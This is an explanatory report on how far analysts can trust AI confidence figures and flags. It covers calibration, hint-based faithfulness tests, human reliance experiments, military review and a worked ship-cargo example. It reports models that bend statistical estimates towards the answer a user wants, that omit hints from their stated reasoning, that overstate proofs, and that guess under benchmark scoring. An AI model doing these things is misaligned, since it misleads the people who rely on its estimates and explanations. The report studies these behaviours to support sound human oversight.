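A model will also state its confidence as a percentage if asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. The percentage can be especially uninformative when the model is small. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did.

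The stated figure can also hide doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to recover that doubt from the model's probabilities for the digit after "0." in its answer. Suppose the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60 per cent and the digit 5 a probability of 40 per cent. It will usually write a figure above 0.9, but the weighted average of the midpoints of the two ranges is 0.79 (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55). Many commercial products do not show users these probabilities.

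The last number is agreement among repeated answers. If eight of ten attempts name the same port, the software may report 80 per cent confidence. Agreement measures stability, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee correctness. A model that always made the faulty join in the earlier port example would return the same wrong total every time.

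### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. To measure it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with very hard questions. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. It stated a probability for each and then tried to solve them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or had faulty wording.

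| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87 = 51.3 points

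The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. These probabilities still helped to rank the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and random guessing scores 50 per cent. The 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75 per cent included four of the nine it solved.

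A low ECE can be just as incomplete. A tool that is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero. Its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to doubt, so a buyer needs to see both measures.

Khaitan and colleagues' result is an extreme case. The model chose the problems because it rated its chances highly, which favours overestimates. It was also predicting whether it would find a solution, not judging an answer it had already given.

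### Forecasts and answers from documents

Forecasting questions make a good test of stated confidence because a model can't have memorised the answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. The models answered 64 to 69 per cent correctly. When they gave their confidence as above 90 per cent, they were wrong 15 to 32 per cent of the time, even though the prompt told them to be calibrated.

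Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 12 points, but its forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave an average probability of 95 per cent happened 70 per cent of the time, and events it gave an average of 5 per cent happened 19 per cent of the time. These groups contained only 20 and 36 forecasts, respectively.

GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error of 39.5 points, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. That conclusion is doubtful because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The correct answer to 60 per cent of the questions was "no", yet GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 per cent only once. If so, the scoring would have treated a confident, correct "no" as a serious error.

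*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions with the combined forecasts of people using the site Metaculus. It scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, called the Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the Metaculus users scored 0.084. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, so here too agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

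A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But every model tested was overconfident when it predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions about the future.

When a model answers from documents, its confidence also has to reflect whether the search found the right ones. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models' confidence matched their accuracy very closely when one of ten retrieved passages was relevant, but less closely when none was.

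*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found a similar pattern on three sets of test questions, two of them purely medical.

| Question set | Right without documents | Change with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 89% |
| MedQA | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 78% |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 51% |

On MedXpertQA, the question set where documents helped most, the model's confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions about classified events are probably most like this set, because a commercial model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

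No way of measuring confidence solves the problem. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4o on scientific claims. Stated confidence and word probabilities each had an expected calibration error of about 37 points. Checking whether the model's judgements agreed under different assumptions reduced the error to 30 points, which is still large.

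### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

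Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests, like the database benchmarks described earlier, give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76, despite giving 24 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score only 52, while the first would still score 70. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and expect little from adding more hallucination tests.

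*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which teaches models to sound sure. Neither paper shows how much of a given product's overconfidence comes from scoring, but an agency that chooses software only by the number of right answers will favour the same guessing.

### Correcting the figures

Testers can correct a model's probabilities using questions whose answers they know. Temperature scaling uses one number, T, to make all the probabilities less extreme, or more extreme if the model is underconfident. For a yes-or-no answer, it raises the odds to the power of 1/T. If T is 2, a stated probability of 95 per cent (odds of 19 to 1) becomes about 81 per cent (4.4 to 1). Conformal methods instead return a set of possible answers, such as "port A or port B", large enough to contain the right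 one in a chosen share of cases, say 90 per cent.

Both corrections can fail if new cases differ from the test cases. Suppose a classifier gives a ship a 70 per cent probability of smuggling, and that figure is accurate where 10 in every 100 ships are smuggling. On a route where only 1 in 100 ships is smuggling, the same evidence supports a probability of about 17.5 per cent.

Training can also improve calibration, but calibration is again worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, a training method reduced the ECE of confidence based on repeated answers from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The trained model was therefore slightly less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the original model was on familiar ones.

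An agency can build its own table from the test questions described earlier. If 30 of 40 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 per cent were right, the best estimate of accuracy for similar answers is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 86 per cent.

### When the question hints at the answer

A model's confidence and conclusions can both depend on what the user seems to want. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this for conclusions in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They gave 14 models invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They knew the right answer because they had built the price rises into the data. By the end of the period, mergers had raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4.2 per cent.

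The neutral request began, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." In the other versions, the user wanted "to show" either that hospitals raised prices or that they did not. The data and the underlying question stayed the same. The researchers ran each version 15 or 30 times per model and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in all.

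The more accurate models generally reported larger effects when the user wanted to show a price rise and smaller ones when the user wanted to show none. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate when the wording was neutral, but their estimates fell sharply towards zero when the user wanted to show no effect.

Allen and Peterson conclude that capability and stability can trade off. Part of that result may come from their measure, which divides the change in an estimate by the neutral estimate. A fall from 2 per cent to zero counts as complete compliance, while a fall from 20 to 15 per cent counts as only one-quarter compliance. Accurate models gave small estimates in this study, so the same change in percentage points made them look less stable.

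Another objection is that "I want to show" reads as an instruction to argue one side. The researchers reply that a helpful assistant could change its presentation but should not alter its estimate of the effect. The study covers one kind of statistical analysis, and newer models may behave differently.

It is safer for an analyst to leave the hoped-for answer out of the question, for example by asking "What was the Orla carrying, and what evidence points each way?" instead of "Show that the Orla was carrying missile parts." The question "Why did the ship hide its position?" is also leading because it assumes the ship stopped reporting its position on purpose. Earlier messages in the same conversation may have a similar effect, so it is better to ask important questions in a new session.

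Allen and Peterson also suggest testing a conclusion with neutral, supportive and opposing versions of the question. If the answer changes while the data stay the same, the wording is influencing it. The analyst should then go back to the records, because averaging the answers would not remove the bias.

### Whether the reasons are the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reflects what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

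*Lie to Me* (2026) used such tests on a range of reasoning models. Its results depended heavily on how it judged the text. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases according to one automated judge and 82.6 per cent according to another method. They were less likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. They also mentioned the hint less often in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. By a rough keyword count, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5 per cent of its reasoning texts but only 72.5 per cent of its answers, and most other models had a wider gap. An analyst who sees only the final answer may therefore miss the hint's influence.

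*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is reasonable, since a short explanation always leaves something out, and it means these percentages don't directly measure how often reasons are false. But it doesn't give an analyst a way to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

Even a technically sound reason can favor the conclusion the user wanted. In Allen and Peterson's data, prices rose gradually after a merger, so a good analysis had to allow for a delay. Few models did, and most of those were leading models whose user wanted to show a price rise. Allowing for the delay makes the estimated rise larger.

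A plausible explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models can write one for wrong answers too. Suppose a model gives a plausible explanation for 98 per cent of its right answers and 95 per cent of its wrong ones. The explanation then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.03. Khaitan and colleagues saw the model repeatedly treat a plausible first step as a full proof, including on the problem it rated itself 90 per cent likely to solve.

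Reasons are more useful as a list of things to check. If an explanation cites a report, a date or a calculation, the analyst can examine it without trusting the model. The analyst can also remove the cited report and ask again. If the model reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the report was probably not essential. This test is an inference from how the hint experiments work.

### Likelihood and confidence in official language

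American and British analysts have standard terms for probability. The American terms are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
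| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

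The scales do not match exactly. An American analyst would call a probability of 42 per cent "unlikely", but a British one would call it a "realistic possibility".

Both systems separate likelihood from analytic confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or an event will happen. Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for that judgement is. Britain rates it high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The American directive prohibits putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "The ship is probably carrying prohibited cargo. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one port agent."

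American usage is less consistent. The National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, says analysts and agencies struggled because the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels. The current version lists factors that confidence may rest on, but still does not define "high" or "low". *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces an older official explanation that associates high confidence with high-quality information from multiple sources.

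None of the four machine numbers measures how well sources support a claim. A chatbot's "high confidence" may mean only that it gave the same answer several times. If an analyst copies the phrase into a report, readers may take it to mean that several good sources support the claim.

A model and its reader may also understand the same probability word differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did in earlier studies, but generally gave them higher probabilities. A reader may therefore underestimate the probability that a model attaches to "unlikely". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for models (a roughly even chance on the American scale) and 37 per cent for people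 ("unlikely" on the same scale).

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four smaller models differed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The study tested the phrases without context, and its human figures come from much older research.

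People's ordinary readings can also differ from the official ranges. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median human judgements of 70 per cent for "likely", which fits both scales, and 20 per cent for "unlikely", which is at the bottom of the American range and below the British one.

When a model writes "possible" or "unlikely", it may not be using an official scale. The analyst is safer asking for a number, comparing it with the tool's record on similar questions, and choosing the official term only after weighing the evidence.

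## When analysts trust flags too much or too little

An analyst who knows how often a tool is right can still accept its bad flags or dismiss good ones. Researchers have measured how people handle machine advice, but mostly by testing members of the public on unclassified material, so their findings apply to classified work only by analogy.

### Accepting and rejecting flags

A flag can be right or wrong, and the analyst can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

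| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is right | Correct use | Underreliance |
| Flag is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means accepting flags when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right decisions that the person rejects. Automation bias leads to overreliance, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good, leads to underreliance.

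Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The organisation operating the system normally relied on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the American warship Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

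An analyst's average level of trust reveals little about either error. Suppose two analysts each review the same 100 flags, 40 of which are right, and each accepts 40. One accepts 34 right flags and six wrong ones, so her underreliance is 15 per cent and her overreliance 10 per cent. The other accepts 16 right flags and 24 wrong ones, no better than choosing at random. His rates are 60 and 40 per cent, although a log of accepted flags would show the same level of trust for both. He needs to get better at telling right flags from wrong ones, and telling him to be more sceptical wouldn't help much. If he accepted only 20 flags at random, his overreliance would fall to 20 per cent, but his underreliance would rise to 80 per cent.

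The table also leaves out cases the machine never flagged. An analyst who assumes that no flag means no threat makes an error of omission, which the experiments below mostly did not test.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

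People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them cautious. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure willingness to follow advice, not automation bias itself.

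In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When the advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

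The cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting good advice. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of all trials, and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The civilian results cover 1,592 trials, close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (702 × 5 × 45 per cent, or about 1,580), so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The advice was also right only about half the time, so anyone who noticed this had good reason to ignore the advice.

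The comparison also does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and they were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole, though he thinks the result shows what training could achieve.

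A larger military study, "Black Box Warfare", tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. So the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests is too simple, at least in experiments where participants know their judgement is being studied. But distrust isn't necessarily safer, because a person may reject a correct warning that civilians are present.

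### When advice helps

A person working with AI often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

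The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

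Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an analyst who knows the ships on a route should review flags about them, while one from another desk might make the results worse. But the experiments varied widely and predate current models. An average score also counts all mistakes equally, however much harm each would do.

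People without specialist knowledge are poor at spotting a language model's mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people recruited online to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' estimates had an AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, of 59 to 60 per cent, little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 75 to 78 per cent.

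Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time, so rejecting the model's answer did not help them.

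### Soldiers and serving analysts

Published experiments with serving intelligence analysts are hard to find. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed research on AI for open-source intelligence and found no paper that tested whether AI support makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

The closest test of a typed-question tool is in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-nine soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool called deepCOM, which summarised articles and answered plain-language questions with references, and the other 15 had only keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts supplied the reference answers, taking almost four hours on average.

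The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. Their advantage was clear on questions with short, factual answers, but not on questions that required a longer argument based on ambiguous information. They were no more confident in their judgements than the soldiers without AI. One of the researchers works for the AI company Aleph Alpha. The strict time limit favoured a tool that reduces reading.

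The test included two trick questions, including one about which other nations took part in an air strike that the United States carried out alone. The tool answered both incorrectly. Yet the soldiers who used it scored higher than those who didn't on every question but one, so they must have scored higher on at least one of the trick questions despite the tool's wrong answer.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested how well 32 analysts employed by the US government could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, before and after half an hour of training. They didn't test the analysts' use of flags. Accuracy was 72 per cent before the training and about 9 points higher after it. Most of the gain came from real photographs, about a third of which the analysts had at first called fake. This matters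 because training people to spot fakes often makes them suspicious of everything. The second test followed the training immediately, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts who look for crimes by the same offender frequently compared the AI software's suggestions with traditional analysis of offenders' behaviour. This is a good habit, but it catches more errors when the other method uses different evidence.

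### False alarms and rare threats

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones, a problem called alarm fatigue. In the earlier example of 100,000 voyages, software raised about 1,009 flags and nine were right. An analyst reviewing them in random order would see an average of 100 wrong flags before the first right one. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 84 hours.

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare. A likely reason is that searchers who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. This suggests that analysts may miss a larger share of true flags in real work than in a test where half the flags are true. If the detector flags 90 per cent of smugglers and the analyst recognises 70 per cent of those flagged, the two steps together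 catch 63 per cent of all smugglers.

The analyst may never learn about these misses. If nobody investigates a dismissed flag, the dismissal appears to have been right, which makes the next flag easier to dismiss.

Very reliable software creates a similar problem because its errors are rare. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update reduces wrong flags from 20 in every 100 to five, but users become less careful and accept 80 per cent of the wrong flags instead of 30 per cent. Wrong flags would fall by three quarters, but the number users accept would fall by only a third, from six to four.

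Raising the threshold for flags reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. It may be better to group flags that share a cause, so that 30 ships affected by one failed receiver produce a single item to review.

### Which remedies work

Analysts may form more independent opinions if they judge a record before seeing whether it was flagged. The aircraft experiments can't show whether this works, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Nobody can judge 100,000 voyages unaided, but a colleague could give the analyst a sample of flagged and unflagged records with the flags hidden. The analyst would write down a verdict on each record before seeing the flags.

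**Showing uncertainty** has mixed results. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Analysts might benefit more than these participants because they can check doubtful answers against the records.

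The source of the uncertainty figure also matters. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be right under both descriptions. A vendor's claim of extensive testing could mislead analysts in the same way.

The evidence that explanations help is weak. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes and repeat offending with an AI's help, and adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In "Black Box Warfare", explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Reducing aversion helps only if the recommendations are good enough to deserve more trust.

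Showing sources lets an analyst check a claim, but people may trust an answer just because it has citations. The deepCOM test can't show how much sources help on their own, because its users also had summaries and a better search tool. Searching online to check misinformation can even make people more likely to believe it, according to a 2024 study cited by Kamali and colleagues. An analyst who searches for a false claim may similarly find only copies of it.

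**Training** has the most direct evidence from serving analysts, although only for judging images. The type of training seems to matter. Kamali and colleagues cite one study in which a written checklist, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. In another, training helped people recognise generated faces but made them about 5 points less accurate on real ones. These results suggest that analysts learning to judge flags should practise on both correct and incorrect ones from their agency's own system.

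**Feedback on past flags** would show analysts which kinds they tend to misjudge. The aircraft experiments don't measure its effect because they gave feedback to every group, and only in the practice rounds. To provide feedback, agencies have to investigate enough flags to establish which were right, including some that analysts dismissed.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 30 per cent of wrong flags, and either can reject a flag. Only 9 per cent of wrong flags get past both if their errors are independent, but 30 per cent still do if the second reviewer copies the first. Two independent reviewers also reject more correct flags than one does. If each rejects 10 per cent of them, together they reject 19 per cent.

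Apart from the half-hour of training, the time costs below are inferences from what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Judging first | A full review of each sampled record |
| Showing uncertainty | Seconds per flag, after testers have checked the figures |
| Explanations | Reading time, which grows with their length |
| Showing sources | Minutes for each source that the analyst opens |
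| Training | Half an hour in the image experiment, plus any refreshers |
| Feedback | Little for the analyst, but investigators must resolve old flags |
| Second reviewer | About as long as the first review |

An agency doesn't have the resources to use all of these measures for every flag. Second reviews make most sense for flags that could lead to a report or an operation, while the effort put into training and feedback can help analysts judge many flags.

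### Does a human in the loop keep control?

Many rules for military AI call for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Supporters argue that this keeps judgement and responsibility with people. The Israeli results are consistent with that argument, since personnel became more reluctant to follow the machine when more civilian lives were at risk. Kahn and colleagues add that over-trust is mainly a problem of human error and training, so better preparation can reduce it.

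Critics reply that speed and volume can make approval a formality. Kahn and colleagues summarise warnings from several scholars that such systems could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. The time available for each review depends on staffing. If a cell had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours with half its staff on duty at any time, a staff of 2,000 could give each target 24 hours of one person's attention, while a staff of 20, the size of the Maven cell described earlier, could give each about 14 minutes.

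This calculation shows the pressure but doesn't describe any real campaign, because staff may prepare targets long before a war. Reports about review times can also be wrong. Early accounts of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

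Giving reviewers more time is not enough if they rely on the same faulty record as the software. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, but a closer look at the false report on the Chinese ship did stop the boarding. Reviewers also need the authority to say no. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if an organisation officially instructs staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an individual's bias.

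Owen Daniels told Military Times that meaningful control requires a thorough understanding of a system's limits. By that standard, a signed approval form is little proof of meaningful control. But a careful reviewer should approve 95 per cent of flags if 95 per cent are right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that review is a formality.

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding flags it knows are wrong to an exercise. If the reviewers reject 34 of 40, they are catching most errors, at a rate of 85 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 71 to 93 per cent. If they reject only two, the review is catching almost none. The exercise should also include correct flags, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. It should run at the pace of real operations with the same number of staff, since reviewers with an hour per flag may catch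 mistakes they would miss in 14 minutes.

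## Judging one flag and reporting it

An analyst usually has to decide what to do about a flag without time for every check described so far. The procedure below puts those checks in order and ends with a decision. The order is inferred from the earlier evidence and has not been tested. The example is invented, including its costs and probabilities, but the reporting rules are official American rules.

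### Eight steps

1. State the claim in one sentence that evidence could prove wrong, naming the ship, the date and the exact cargo or act.
2. Read the query, or a plain-language restatement of it, to see what the software looked for.
3. Open the original records behind the main claim and read them in full.
4. Count the independent sources for each part of the claim.
5. Find out how often earlier flags of the same kind proved right.
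6. List the innocent explanations, and for each one the evidence that would separate it from the suspicious one.
7. Update the probability, starting from the record of earlier flags.
8. Drop the flag, hold it and collect more evidence, report it, or escalate it.

Dropping a flag means closing it with a written reason. Holding it means asking for a specific piece of missing evidence by a set date. Reporting it means sending the finding, with its uncertainty, to people who may need it. Escalating it means taking it straight to someone who can order an operation, before the normal review is complete. An analyst who escalates a flag should list the steps not yet done.

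### A ship said to carry centrifuge parts

On a Monday in November, a system flags a freighter called the Tamsin, which is due at port C on Thursday. The screen shows "Carrying centrifuge parts", three supporting reports and "high confidence". Centrifuges spin material to separate its heavier components from its lighter ones. Some enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, but others separate cream from milk or water from sewage sludge.

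The wording on the screen would also be true if the Tamsin were delivering centrifuge parts to a dairy, so the analyst restates the claim: "The Tamsin is carrying parts made for centrifuges that enrich uranium."

The query selected ships that were bound for a particular region and had a certain cargo code on their manifests. The code covers parts for every kind of centrifuge. The query worked as written, but nothing in it concerned uranium.

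The analyst then opens the originals. The manifest lists 14 crates under that code, addressed to a trading company. A port agent wrote the first of the three reports after reading the manifest. The second report, from a partner agency, repeats the first and adds the words "possible nuclear use" without giving evidence. The third comes from an informant who has never seen the ship. He says the trading company once bought equipment for the state's nuclear agency.

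Two of the three reports are therefore based on the manifest that triggered the flag. Only the informant provides new evidence, and it concerns the buyer rather than the cargo.

Investigators resolved a random sample of 110 earlier flags raised by this code, and one was right, according to the agency's records. That is 0.9 per cent, the same rate as for the flagged voyages in the earlier calculation. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 5 per cent.

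| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Parts for a dairy, sewage works or laboratory | An invoice with the part numbers of an industrial machine, and a final customer who owns one |
| A clerk entered the wrong code | A booking form or weight that fits other goods |
| The manifest belongs to another ship or voyage | A registration number or date that does not match |
| Parts for uranium enrichment | A specification that no industrial machine needs, or a final customer with no industrial use for the parts |

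An invoice would do most to separate these explanations, and it is cheaper to obtain than a search of the ship.

The analyst starts from odds of 1 to 109. Suppose half of the companies that buy enrichment parts have dealt with a nuclear agency before, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary importers. If the informant's report is true, it multiplies the odds by 10, giving 10 to 109, or a probability of about 8 per cent. Because the sample of past flags is small, the probability could be as low as about 2 per cent or as high as about 34 per cent. An analyst who treated all three reports as independent and multiplied by 10 each time would have reached 90 per cent.

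### How likely is likely enough

Whether 8 per cent is enough depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, F the cost of acting on a false flag, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is a mistake only if the flag is false, so its average cost over many such flags is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the flag is a mistake only if it is true, so its average cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

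(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and therefore

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any unit will do.

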